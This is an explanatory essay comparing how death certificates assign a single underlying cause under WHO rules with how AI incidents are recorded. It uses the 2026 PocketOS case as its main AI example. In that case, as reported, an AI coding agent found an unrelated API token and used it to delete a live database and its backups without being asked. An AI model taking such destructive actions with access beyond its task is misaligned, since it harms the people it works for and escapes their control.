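# Assigning causes to AI incidents, with lessons from death certificates

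## Why one event has several causes and records usually name one

A cause of death is the disease, injury or event that an official record gives as the reason a person died. Where registration works well, a doctor writes the causes on a death certificate, usually as a chain of several conditions, and a statistics office then counts the death under one of them. Governments use these counts to learn how many people die of lung cancer, in road crashes or from falls. Records of AI incidents are much newer. Definitions of an AI incident differ, but it is roughly an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. People who record these incidents face a problem familiar to doctors and statisticians, which is that a harm has several causes but the record often has room for only one.

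### A carpet, a hip and pneumonia

The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases supplies the codes for causes of death. The *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022), which accompanies the eleventh edition, includes a worked example in which a patient tripped on a carpet, broke a hip, developed pneumonia and died. The death certificate lists the three events on separate lines, starting with the latest: pneumonia, due to hip fracture, due to tripping on a carpet.

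Suppose a patient trips on a carpet, breaks a hip, develops pneumonia and dies. A ward doctor could name pneumonia as the cause of death, a surgeon the broken hip, and a relative the carpet. All three would be right, and they could agree on all the facts.

In mortality statistics, each answer has a name. The pneumonia is the *immediate cause*, the last condition or event before the death, which WHO also calls the terminal cause. The trip is the *underlying cause*, which started the chain, and the fracture between them is an *intermediate cause*. An underlying cause can begin years before the death. In an example from the Washington State Department of Health's *Cause of Death Certification Examples* (2025), the immediate cause is a stoppage of the upper bowel that began three days before the death. The stoppage resulted from two years of inflammation of the pancreas, and the underlying cause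 of both was ten years of alcoholism.

A *contributing factor* makes an outcome more likely or worse without being a link in the main chain of causes. The Australian Bureau of Statistics gives the example of a person who fell down the stairs at home, broke the neck of the thigh bone, had an operation to fix the bone, and died of pneumonia three weeks after the fall. The doctor enters those four events as the chain and puts the patient's frailty, which had lasted three years, in a separate part of the form as a contributing factor. The operation is a link in the chain even though it was the proper treatment and nobody suggests that the surgeon did anything wrong, so recording something as a cause does not imply that anyone was at fault.

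Some writers call the immediate cause the "proximate cause", since "proximate" means nearest, but lawyers use the phrase for a cause close enough to the harm to carry liability. The U.S. Supreme Court's *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. McBride* (2011) explains that injuries have countless causes and not all of them should lead to liability, so courts use "proximate cause" as shorthand for where they draw the line. The railway company in that case had proposed a jury instruction under which a proximate cause "need not be the only cause, nor the last or nearest cause". A lawyer might therefore argue that the loose carpet was a proximate cause of the patient's death, while a doctor who used the phrase would mean the pneumonia.

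### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American firm that makes booking software for car-rental companies. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what is publicly known comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* relates his account. The agent was doing a routine task in the firm's staging environment, a version of the system kept for testing, when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It found an API token (a digital key that lets one program give commands to another) unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held both the live data and the latest backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

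At least three things had to go wrong together. One was a *model flaw*, a defect in the model's own behaviour. The model ran a destructive command that nobody had asked for, without checking what the command would destroy. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying", but an explanation written after the event is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour.

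Then there was a *deployment choice*, a decision about where, how and with what safeguards to run a model. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor had safeguards of its own, but neither stopped the command, and Railway's interface carried it out at once without asking for confirmation. (Railway fits the label only loosely, because it neither built the agent nor ran it.)

The third was an act of the user. Critics on social media said that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That is fair but incomplete, because a key that could delete live data was stored where the agent could find it. Storing the backups in the same volume is best seen as a contributing factor, because it did not cause the deletion but made the result far worse.

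The patient's causes formed a chain, in which the trip broke the hip and the broken hip led to the pneumonia. The conditions at PocketOS arose separately, in different companies, and together did harm. The stray key did not make the agent guess, and the guess was not the reason Railway's interface lacked a confirmation step. A form with a single column of "due to" lines therefore suits the patient's case better than the database's.

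People who looked at the event picked different causes. Crane blamed both suppliers and thought Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's", because they lay in the architecture and exposed every customer. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab attributed the event to missing guardrails. *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database*, from the technology publisher O'Reilly, argued that AI had amplified existing problems and was not itself the cause. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026), a machine classifier filled in the main cause as just "AI".

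### What the answer is for

Some of these people may be wrong, but much of their disagreement would remain even if they all had perfect information, because they want to know the cause for different purposes. The three most important purposes are preventing the next case, deciding who is liable, and counting cases.

To prevent the next case, someone has to break a link in the chain of events. WHO gives this as its reason for focusing on the underlying cause, since if nobody trips, neither the fracture nor the pneumonia follows. But the earliest link is not always the easiest to break. A hospital cannot fasten down its patients' carpets, but it can watch people with broken hips for the first signs of pneumonia. After the PocketOS deletion, the quickest fix was at Railway. Until that week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), a deletion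 order sent through the API took effect immediately and nobody could undo it. Railway fixed this within days, and the change also protects its customers against mistakes by other models and by tired engineers. Railway's interface was the quickest part to fix, but that does not make it "the" cause of the loss.

Courts decide who should pay for harm, and they can divide responsibility among several parties. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla with the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*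 (2025). It ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 a federal judge refused to overturn the verdict, and an appeal was likely (Insurance Journal, 2026). A table that counts each incident once cannot record that 67–33 split. It must list the crash under either the driver or the car, unless it has a category for both.

The legal answer also depends on which law applies, even when the facts are the same. In the Supreme Court's railway case, a locomotive engineer named Robert McBride injured his hand on a brake after his employer made him take out an awkward set of engines over his protest. Under the federal statute for railway workers, he had to show only that the company's negligence played some part in the injury, however small. The jury set his damages at $275,000 and took off a third for his own negligence. The company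 wanted a stricter test that required a direct relation between its conduct and the injury, and argued that a jury applying that test might have found the connection too indirect.

When statisticians count each death once, under one cause, the causes add up to the number of deaths, and countries and years can be compared. They call this *single-cause tabulation*, and the cause they select is the underlying one. The national figures therefore record the patient who tripped on the carpet as a fall and leave out the pneumonia. *Multiple-cause tabulation* counts every cause on every certificate, so it includes the pneumonia, but its totals exceed the number of deaths. Comparison depends more on everyone applying the same rule than on the rule giving the best answer in each case. WHO acknowledges that some of its coding instructions may look wrong to a doctor, but countries must follow them anyway,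 because if one country made its own corrections, its figures could not be compared with the rest.

In practice, one record has to serve several of these purposes, and some others. *Guidance for doctors completing medical certificates of cause of death*, which applies in England and Wales, reminds doctors that what they write goes to the family, both as an explanation of the death and as medical history that later generations may need. The same words are then used to compile statistics. Using one record this way is efficient, but readers can easily misread an answer chosen for one purpose as serving another. For example, the word "AI" in the database's entry on PocketOS is a label for sorting incidents, but a reader could easily take it for a verdict on Anthropic.

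### Who keeps the records

Death registration involves three parties. The *certifier*, usually the doctor who attended the patient, judges from the evidence which conditions led to the death and writes them on the certificate. The *coder*, a person or a program, turns those words into standard ICD codes and applies the international rules that select the underlying cause. The national statistics office or a similar authority compiles the results and sends them to WHO, which publishes them as each country's official figures.

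AI incident recording has no such division of labour, and no single register. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, survey the main efforts:

- The AI Incident Database takes in reports from the public, and its editors gather the reports about one event under a numbered incident.
- The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, finds incidents in the news and classifies them automatically.
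- The AIAAIC Repository (the letters stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts public submissions and includes events that could have caused harm.
- The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts incidents by the kind of risk and by whether a human or an AI was the main cause, on purpose or not, before or after deployment.
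- Laws call for reports of their own: the EU's AI Act provides for reports of "serious incidents" to the authorities, and California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The public databases mostly work from what journalists and the people involved have published. Nobody who compiles them has the direct knowledge that a doctor has of a patient they treated. The OECD monitor's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is an extreme case because an AI wrote both the summary and the reasons for counting the event as an incident. The entry lists economic and reputational harm and attributes both to the agent's "autonomous decision", without giving a chain of causes.

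### Where the comparison is weak

Deaths are usually easy to recognise, and each person dies only once. Families also need a death certificate because burial and inheritance legally require one, so nearly every death is registered where the system works. Worldwide, WHO (2026) estimates that about 61 million people died in 2023. Only about a third of those deaths were reported with any cause, and about a fifth had meaningful ICD codes. The countries that register deaths well are the ones worth studying as a model, but even the global shortfall can be measured because WHO can estimate the total number of deaths.

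The people who run AI incident databases have no such total to check their counts against. They learn of an incident if a journalist writes about it or somebody reports it to them, and they have to decide what counts as one. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* contrasts AI with aviation, where a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident" and one that burns them is an "accident". AI has no such clear lines, according to the paper, so the database's editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. Sidhu and colleagues list open questions: whether a near miss belongs in the count, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model does to many people. Until somebody settles these questions, a statement such as "a third of AI incidents began with a model flaw" has no firm meaning, however carefully people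 judged the individual cases.

There is also no agreement on what the reports are for. Sidhu and colleagues found that some frameworks aim to collect enough detail for a causal analysis from the start, while others collect little at first and leave the root cause to a later report. WHO bases its choice of the underlying cause on the purpose of its statistics, which is to help prevent deaths.

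## How a death certificate is filled in and one cause is chosen

WHO has a standard form for the doctor who certifies a death and a twelve-step procedure for the coder who later chooses one cause for the national tables. If the doctor fills in the form perfectly, the start of the chain of events that led to death is alone on the lowest line, like the trip on the carpet in the hip fracture example, and the coder hardly needs the procedure. Many of the steps deal with certificates on which the doctor has listed the conditions in an impossible order, put several on one line, or entered the start of the chain in the wrong part of the form.

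### The form

The medical section of the form has two parts. Part 1 has four lines, lettered a to d, with the words "due to" between them. The doctor puts the immediate cause on line a, the condition that led to it on line b, and so on downwards, using only as many lines as the chain needs. Part 2 is for contributing factors, such as the frailty of the Australian patient who fell down the stairs. Next to each condition the doctor writes how long before the death it began. A technical note from the pandemic, *Medical certification, ICD mortality coding, and reporting mortality associated with COVID-19*, includes this example, in which Part 2 is blank:

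| Line | Cause of death | Time from onset to death |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Acute respiratory distress syndrome | 2 days |
| 1b (due to) | Pneumonia | 10 days |
| 1c (due to) | COVID-19 | 14 days |

The times run from the onset of each condition, which may be long before anyone diagnosed it, and a doctor who does not know the date of onset gives a best estimate. The times also help check the chain. If a doctor writes that a two-month illness was due to a four-day one, the stated cause began after its effect, so WHO tells coders not to accept the link.

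WHO advises doctors to begin with the immediate cause and work back in time until they get "very close to the time the patient was healthy". They should put one condition on each line, avoid abbreviations, and never give only the mode of dying, such as cardiac arrest. If thorough testing or an autopsy fails to find the cause, they should write "unknown", which WHO prefers to speculation. Partial doubt, however, is lost in coding. Coders ignore words such as "suspected" and "possible", so "suspected diabetes" is coded as diabetes, and a doctor who is only fairly sure has to either assert the disease or leave it out.

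Further down, the form has questions about surgery, pregnancy, newborn babies and external events. It also has a box for the *manner of death*. The Global Health Advocacy Incubator (2020), a public health group, distinguishes the manner, which describes the circumstances of the death, from the cause, which is a medical diagnosis. The options for manner are disease, accident, intentional self-harm, assault, legal intervention and war. A doctor can also mark it as pending investigation, unknown or impossible to determine.

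The manner of death can change which cause the statisticians count. In WHO's table for deaths from an unspecified drug, the coder uses a code for assault if the doctor marked assault, and a code for undetermined intent if the doctor could not determine the manner. If the doctor marked "pending investigation" or "unknown", the coder classes the death as unintentional. A death that police are still investigating can therefore be counted as an accident.

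In 1855, an international statistical congress recommended that countries ask the attending doctor for the cause of death. Countries had no agreed way of choosing among several causes until 1948, when a conference in Paris approved the death certificate form, the underlying cause as the main one to tabulate, and rules for selecting it. According to WHO's *Cause of death*, the form had not been updated for more than 50 years when the current version was introduced in 2016, because each change forces countries to revise their laws and computer systems.

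### What the doctor decides and what the coder decides

The doctor uses clinical judgement to decide what happened to the patient and describes it on the form in ordinary medical language. The coder then decides which statistical category the death belongs in, without reconsidering the diagnosis. Because doctors do not need to know any ICD codes or selection rules, they fill in the form in the same way whichever edition of the ICD their country uses.

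WHO says certificate software must not offer the certifying doctor lists or other prompts, because these "necessarily limit the range of diagnoses". A tired doctor who sees "pneumonia" on a menu might click on it instead of typing something more exact, and nobody reading the record later could tell.

The ban is harder to apply now that many doctors type their certificates. DHIS2's *ICD-11 COD App*, an add-on to a health data system, includes WHO's own coding tool, which appears when the user enters the conditions. WHO recommends such tools for coding, and a search based on the doctor's words is less leading than a menu, but the two can look much alike on a screen. WHO also advises keeping the doctor's exact wording in one field and the code in another, so someone can check the coding at any time.

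Coders must take the doctor's word for most things. They must accept a "due to" link as far as possible unless WHO lists it as one to reject. Even an improbable link stands if an unreported step in between would explain it, although the coder may not add that step to the record. This principle predates the form. Jacques Bertillon, the Paris statistician whose 1893 list grew into the ICD, wrote guidelines on how clerks should classify what a doctor had written without guessing what the doctor might have meant.

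Before choosing a cause, the coder assigns a code to every condition on the certificate, including those in Part 2. Many of the selection rules depend on which conditions appear together, so a coder who skipped some could pick the wrong cause. Researchers can also use the full set of codes to study avoidable complications or the effect of a second illness, which a table of underlying causes would not show.

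### Finding the starting point

In keeping with its aim of prevention, WHO defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death" or, for a violent or accidental death, the circumstances that produced the injury. Steps SP1 to SP8 are used to find the start of this chain of events, which WHO calls the *starting point*, on certificates that vary widely in quality.

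Under SP1, if the doctor has reported only one condition, in either part, that condition is the starting point. Under SP2, if the doctor has used only one line of Part 1, the coder provisionally takes the first condition on that line. For example, if line a reads "Myocardial infarction and diabetes mellitus", the coder takes myocardial infarction (a heart attack). The doctor has not stated that either condition led to the other, so the coder has only their order to go by.

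SP3 applies to certificates with two or more lines in Part 1. The coder checks whether the first condition on the lowest line could have caused everything above it and, if so, provisionally accepts it, even if the lines in between make no sense as a chain. One of WHO's examples has liver metastases (secondary tumours) present for two months on line a, bronchopneumonia present for four days on line b, and stomach cancer on line c. Stomach cancer can cause both of the other conditions, so the coder selects it, even though the order of the lines implies that the pneumonia caused tumours that were there before it.

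If the first condition on the lowest line could not have caused everything above it, the coder looks for a partial chain (SP4). Starting from the immediate cause, the coder goes down line by line, reading each from left to right and taking the first condition that could have caused the previous one. WHO shows what this means for a patient who tripped on a carpet and also had heart disease:

| Line | Fracture written first | Heart failure written first |
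|---|---|---|
| 1a | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| 1b | Hip fracture and heart failure | Heart failure and hip fracture |
| 1c | Tripped on carpet, coronary atherosclerosis | Coronary atherosclerosis and tripped on carpet |
| Starting point | Tripped on carpet | Coronary atherosclerosis |

Coders will choose either a fall or diseased heart arteries as the cause of death from the same five conditions, depending on which the doctor happened to write first. This is medically arbitrary, but two coders who receive the same certificate will agree. They might disagree if each had to decide whether the hip or the heart mattered more. The problem doesn't arise if the doctor follows the advice to put one condition on each line.

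When no chain leads to the immediate cause, the coder falls back on the immediate cause itself (SP5). This is a poor answer because the coder wants the start of the chain and the immediate cause is its end, but applying SP6 often leads to a better one.

At SP6 the coder asks whether something else on the certificate obviously caused the provisional choice. One of WHO's simplest examples is a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen:

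| Part of the form | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1a | Sepsis |
| 1b | Peritonitis |
| 2 | Appendicitis with rupture |

The doctor has reported more than one condition and used two lines of Part 1, so SP1 and SP2 do not apply. Peritonitis can cause sepsis, so at SP3 the coder provisionally chooses peritonitis. But a burst appendix is an obvious cause of peritonitis, so at SP6 the coder switches to appendicitis. The doctor had all the facts but put the most important one, the appendicitis, in Part 2, as if it were a contributing factor. Without SP6, the death would count as one from peritonitis, and anyone counting appendicitis deaths would miss it.

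WHO lists the relationships that count as "obvious". A link that the coder would have accepted if the doctor had written "due to" may not count when the coder has to supply it. The coder must also keep the current choice if the supposed cause began after its effect. When two conditions qualify, the coder again goes by position and selects the one written first. If Part 2 had read "mesenteric embolism, rupture appendicitis", the coder would have selected the embolism, a blocked artery to the gut. The coder repeats SP6 until nothing on the certificate obviously explains the latest choice.

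SP7 removes causes that are too vague to be much use to a health ministry. If the provisional choice is an ill-defined cause such as respiratory failure, and the doctor has also reported something more definite, the coder ignores the ill-defined cause and starts again at SP1. If every entry is ill-defined, the coder has to keep one of them.

SP8 covers conditions that rarely cause death. If a certificate lists hearing loss in Part 1 and ischaemic heart disease (a poor blood supply to the heart) in Part 2, the coder discards the hearing loss and starts again. There are exceptions for trivial conditions that led to something serious. Tooth decay stays as the starting point if it led to an abscess under the jaw and then to sepsis. When a patient with migraine takes too much paracetamol and dies of liver failure, the coder selects the liver failure, as a reaction to the treatment, because the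 migraine itself was not dangerous.

### Replacing the starting point

A reader might expect the procedure to end once the coder has found the beginning of the chain. Instead, steps M1 to M4 can replace it with something else, and the result can be the very condition that the doctor put at the other end. WHO illustrates this with a well-completed certificate:

| Line | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1a | Myocardial infarction |
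| 1b | Coronary atherosclerosis |
| 1c | Generalised atherosclerosis |

Atherosclerosis is a build-up of fatty deposits that narrows the arteries. It had spread through this patient's body, including the arteries of the heart, and led to a heart attack. Generalised atherosclerosis could have caused both conditions listed above it, so at SP3 the coder selects it as the starting point.

At step M1, the coder looks up the starting point in WHO's tables of special instructions. One instruction replaces generalised atherosclerosis with coronary atherosclerosis when both are on the certificate. The coder then looks up coronary atherosclerosis and finds that a heart attack (myocardial infarction) replaces it. No further instruction applies, so national statistics list the heart attack as the underlying cause, although the doctor correctly reported it as the immediate cause.

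WHO allows the starting point to be replaced when one of its consequences is particularly important to public health, or when one code can express both the starting point and its consequence. Atherosclerosis, for example, can end in a heart attack, a stroke or a gangrenous leg, and a table that put all of these under "atherosclerosis" would merge deaths from conditions that health services treat quite differently. The underlying cause is therefore defined as the start of the chain, but in the published figures it is whatever the procedure selects. The two usually agree but can differ.

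Some M1 instructions apply whenever a second condition appears anywhere on the certificate, while others apply only if the doctor reported it as a result of the starting point. For example, if the doctor reports that atherosclerosis caused chronic kidney disease, the death is coded as hypertensive renal disease, a kidney disease linked to high blood pressure. If the doctor puts the kidney disease in Part 2 instead, the death stays under atherosclerosis. Two certificates that list the same diseases can therefore be counted under different causes, depending on which part of the form the doctor used for each disease.

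Under M2, which is less controversial, the coder uses a more precise description of the chosen condition if the certificate has one. For example, the coder records a stroke on line a as a brain haemorrhage if Part 2 lists one, and records tuberculosis that caused meningitis as tuberculous meningitis.

After a replacement at M1 or M2, step M3 may require the coder to return to SP6 and check the new choice for an obvious cause. In one of WHO's examples, the doctor reports sepsis due to "arterial disease, arterial embolism of left leg", with colon cancer in Part 2. The coder first selects arterial disease, then the more precise embolism, and then, on rechecking, the cancer that obviously caused the embolism. The coder skips the recheck if the doctor has correctly reported the new choice as due to another condition, so the coder in the heart attack case does not return to atherosclerosis and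 reverse the replacement made at M1.

### Operations, injuries and mixtures of drugs

M4 covers surgery, injuries, poisoning and pregnancy, for which looking only for the start of the chain tends to give an unhelpful answer. If the coder has arrived at an operation, they assign the death to the reason for operating. For example, the death of a woman who bled to death after a caesarean section for prolonged labour is counted under prolonged labour. If the doctor gives no reason but the name of the operation identifies an organ, the coder infers a disease of that organ, such as a disease of the appendix for an appendectomy. For a woman who died during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, the coder also checks whether pregnancy contributed. If pregnancy made another disease fatal, the coder assigns the death to a maternal category and records the disease as an additional code, so that maternal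 deaths are counted together.

An injury death needs two codes, one for the injury, such as "fractured skull", and one for the external event that caused it, such as "fell from scaffolding". A surgeon or hospital planner may want to know about the injury, and a safety inspector about the event. WHO requires the underlying cause to be the event, not the injury, but also tells coders to record the main injury. The 1948 revision of the ICD introduced this double classification, which people regarded as a bold step. If a country cannot keep both codes, it should keep the one for the event.

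Someone who falls from scaffolding may have several injuries, so WHO also has rules for choosing the main injury. The coder ignores trivial injuries, such as a bruised arm, prefers those in Part 1 to those in Part 2, and uses a ranked list to choose among any that remain. Rules this detailed are hard to keep consistent, even for WHO. In its example of a car driver who collided with a bus, WHO chooses an unspecified brain injury over multiple injuries to the organs of the chest, saying that the brain injury ranks higher, but its list ranks the chest injuries higher.

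The external event can take precedence over a serious illness. In another example, a patient who had recently had a heart attack was on a pump that supported the heart. A hurricane cut the power, the pump stopped, and the patient died with fluid in the lungs. The underlying cause is the hurricane, because under WHO's rule the coder selects the external event when it leads to an incident with a medical device that has not itself broken down or malfunctioned.

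This is probably the closest the mortality rules come to the problem of separating a model flaw from a deployment choice. The medical version is easier, because an engineer can usually establish whether a pump was working before the power failed. At PocketOS, the agent's guess and Railway's missing confirmation step were both defects. Under a rule that starts with whether the device malfunctioned, an investigator would choose the agent as the cause without considering the interface.

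Deaths from mixtures of drugs are a better match for causes that act together. If the doctor puts heroin alone in Part 1 and two other drugs in Part 2, the coder takes this as the doctor's judgement that heroin was the most important, and counts the death under opioids. If the doctor lists heroin and amphetamine together without indicating which mattered more, the coder counts the death under a category for multiple drugs.

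WHO still wants to know which drug most likely caused the death, so the coder adds a code for one of them from a fixed order of priority, in which heroin comes first, cocaine eighth and benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam) eleventh. When alcohol and a single drug appear together, the drug takes priority. The combined category accurately records that the doctor did not single out one drug, and the additional code gives researchers a consistent, if debatable, way to break down the total.

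### Rules that a doctor might dispute

Replacing atherosclerosis with a heart attack is one of many steps where the coder must set medical reasoning aside. Others come earlier, when the coder checks the doctor's causal links against lists of links to reject. Suppose a doctor writes pneumonia, due to influenza, due to leukaemia. The doctor may have good grounds for the last link, because leukaemia weakens the immune system, but the coder must reject it and stop at influenza. WHO does not accept influenza, measles, cholera, malaria or COVID-19 as due to any other condition, not even cancer or HIV. It does accept tuberculosis and typhoid fever as due to cancer, HIV and other conditions that impair the immune system.

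WHO says it may reject a medically acceptable link because a later step in the chain matters more for public health. This is persuasive for infections, because a government that wants to follow an influenza epidemic needs those deaths counted under influenza. But it also means that the total for leukaemia can leave out patients whose doctors traced the death to leukaemia, so anyone who uses the figures has to know which rules produced them.

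Since countries may not correct the rules themselves, a national statistics office that thinks a rule is wrong has to keep following it and send WHO a proposal through an online system. At the end of each February, WHO collects the proposals that need expert review. Expert groups comment on them in two rounds, and a committee that includes national representatives decides by consensus in October. WHO then either corrects the rule for everyone or explains why it should stay. This process is slow, and in the meantime a country may have to publish figures that its own experts consider misleading, but using the same rules everywhere keeps countries' figures comparable.

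The procedure changes slowly. WHO's March 2026 draft of the guide still has steps SP1 to SP8 and M1 to M4, with additions such as instructions for sudden unexplained deaths.

### Programs that apply the rules

A person can follow all these steps by hand, but a country may have hundreds of thousands of certificates a year, and the tables of accepted links and replacements run to many pages. Statistics offices therefore use software such as Iris, which has handled ICD-10 certificates for more than 20 years. France, Italy, Hungary and Sweden asked a German agency, now part of the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM), to set up an institute to maintain Iris, according to BfArM's *Iris Institute*.

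Iris users can enter ICD codes or the doctor's own words. BfArM explains that entering text requires WHO's coding tool or a dictionary that matches expressions to codes. Once somebody has decided how to code an expression, a dictionary ensures that it gets the same code every time. A component called MUSE then uses decision tables based on the ICD rules to select the underlying cause. The tables are separate from the dictionary, so countries with different languages can share them.

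WHO has its own program, DORIS, for use with ICD-11. According to WHO's *DORIS*, it is free, runs online or offline, supports ten languages and can process thousands of certificates at a time. It converts text into codes, selects the underlying cause and exports the result with the rules it applied. If the certificate had atherosclerosis at the bottom but DORIS selected a heart attack, a doctor or statistician can therefore find the rule that led to that choice. UN ESCAP's *WHO Launches Upgraded DORIS Tool to Enhance Global Mortality Data* (2025) reports that version 1.1 added visualisations for transparency and training, and updated the algorithms for infections, cancers, injuries and poisoning.

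People are still involved in choosing the underlying cause. DHIS2's app lets users select it manually or have DORIS do it. The rules are also too incomplete for a program to settle every case. When BfArM released a version of Iris for routine ICD-11 coding, it acknowledged in *Iris version 6 is available for ICD-11 mortality coding* that some rules for multiple causes were unresolved. International experts were still discussing a few, and others had to wait for ICD updates due in 2026 or 2027.

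Iris and DORIS apply published rules to a statement that a doctor has signed. This is a narrower task than that of the AI that wrote the OECD monitor's entry on PocketOS, which worked from news reports, decided what had happened and supplied its own reasons. If Iris or DORIS selects the wrong cause, someone can trace the fault to the code, the rule or the certificate. But neither program can examine the patient, so if the doctor named the wrong disease, it will still miscount the death even when it applies every rule correctly.

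## Errors doctors make on death certificates and how much each matters

Doctors make many mistakes on death certificates, and a coder who applies the rules correctly can undo only some of them. *Death registration and certification in Ghana* (Wiredu, 2025) cites hospital studies that found errors on 17.7% to 96% of certificates. Researchers usually call an error "major" if it could change the underlying cause and "minor" if it could not. They have mostly relied on judgement to classify errors, and they sometimes disagree. One study treated illegible handwriting as major and another as minor.

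### The usual mistakes

Four emergency doctors at a university hospital in Ulsan, South Korea, checked 548 of the hospital's death certificates from the first half of 2020 against the patients' records. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Associated with Major Errors on Death Certificates*, report major errors on 127 (23.2%). They think the rate was low because more than half of the patients had died of cancer, which scans and biopsies had usually confirmed before death.

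The simplest mistake is to give a mode of dying, such as cardiac arrest, as the underlying cause. That entry would fit any death, much as "system malfunction" would fit almost any AI incident. Other doctors list a complication but not the condition that led to it. Some of the Korean patients developed pneumonia after a stroke, but their certificates listed only the pneumonia.

Doctors also put the right conditions in the wrong places. They may reverse the order, listing the stroke as a result of the pneumonia it caused. They may enter competing causes in Part 1, such as a stroke and bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet, when neither led to the other. They may put the underlying cause in Part 2, as in WHO's example of the ruptured appendix, or a contributing factor such as frailty in Part 1. Some write several conditions on one line, and others leave out the durations.

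Doctors may also be vague about injuries and cancers. They may write "accident" without saying what kind, such as a fall or a crash, or "cancer" without naming the organ.

### Ten errors, one at a time

Gamage, Adair and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of errors in medical certification*, measured how such errors affect the statistics. They drew samples from the 2.8 million American certificates for 2017 to match the ages, sexes and broad causes of death of populations at high, middle and low levels of development. Trained certifiers then removed every certificate that had a mistake or a vague underlying cause, which left 1,592. These were "error-free" in that the doctors had filled in the form properly, but the diagnoses could still have been wrong.

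The researchers then damaged the certificates on purpose. They introduced ten common errors, one at a time, ran the altered certificates through Iris, and checked whether it still selected the same underlying cause from a list of 103. They measured the agreement with a statistic called *chance-corrected concordance* (CCC):

CCC = (p − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)

Here p is the share of certificates whose underlying cause stayed the same, and 1/N is an allowance for chance agreement. The result is 1 if no cause changes and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Gamage and colleagues define N as the number of certificates. The number of possible causes would make more sense, because a blind guess among 103 causes would be right about once in 103 tries, but either choice gives nearly the same result here.

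The weight of an error is 1 minus its CCC, which is roughly the share of certificates on which the error changed the underlying cause.

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Ill-defined condition as the underlying cause | 0.573 |
| Competing causes in Part 1 | 0.354 |
| Illegible entry | 0.334 |
| Underlying cause in Part 2 | 0.187 |
| Wrong or missing durations | 0.186 |
| Contributing factor in Part 1 | 0.118 |
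| Wrong order | 0.082 |
| Several causes on one line | 0.074 |
| Cancer not fully specified | 0.147 (depends on the share of cancer deaths) |
| Vague external cause of injury | 0.059 (depends on the share of injury deaths) |

The weights for vaguely described cancers and injuries are low only because most people in the sample died of something else. When Gamage and colleagues score a single certificate for a cancer or injury death, they give the relevant error a weight of 1, because it always produces the wrong code.

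Earlier researchers often classed listing causes in the wrong order and putting several on one line as major errors, but each changed the underlying cause on fewer than one certificate in ten. The selection rules often lead the coder to the right condition if it is somewhere on the form, but the coder cannot use them to turn "respiratory failure" into emphysema if the doctor never mentioned emphysema. In the sample that represented highly developed countries, an ill-defined entry had a weight of about 0.86 when it was the only condition on the certificate.

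Competing causes fit this pattern less well. Each entry may be precise, but the doctor has not chosen between them, so the coder has to go by their position on the form, as with the broken hip and the diseased heart.

The weights are probably too low for many countries. American doctors usually mention the right cause somewhere on the certificate, and Iris applies the rules consistently, whereas many poorer countries code by hand. Real certificates also tend to have several errors. In the Korean hospital, 13 certificates had more than one cause on a line, and the first one listed was an acceptable underlying cause on only three of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that doctors who crowd a line may make other mistakes too. The weights also don't include how often each error occurs, which a country needs to know as well when deciding what to teach its doctors.

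### How common vague causes are

The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates deaths by cause, uses the term "garbage codes" for causes that are too vague or cannot be the underlying cause. It sorts them into four classes by how much they leave open. Forthun, Ellingsen and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records*, give examples:

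| Class | What the code leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the cause was a communicable disease, another disease or an injury | Sudden death |
| 2 | The specific cause, within one or two of those three groups | Accidental exposure to an unspecified factor |
| 3 | Which disease within a chapter of the ICD | Heart disease, unspecified |
| 4 | Which form of a single disease or injury | Pneumonia, unspecified |

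Experts disagree about some codes. For example, the Global Burden of Disease study treats accidental drug poisoning as a garbage code, but WHO does not consider it ill-defined.

Forthun and colleagues studied 248,225 deaths from 2018 to 2023 in Norway, which has a well-developed register, and found that 22.6% had a garbage code as the underlying cause. Heart failure was the most common of these codes. Another 2,526 deaths were coded as "accidental exposure to unspecified factor", which is almost useless to a safety planner. Only about a quarter of the certificates with a garbage code had anything more informative elsewhere, so a better rule for selecting the underlying cause would not have helped with the rest.

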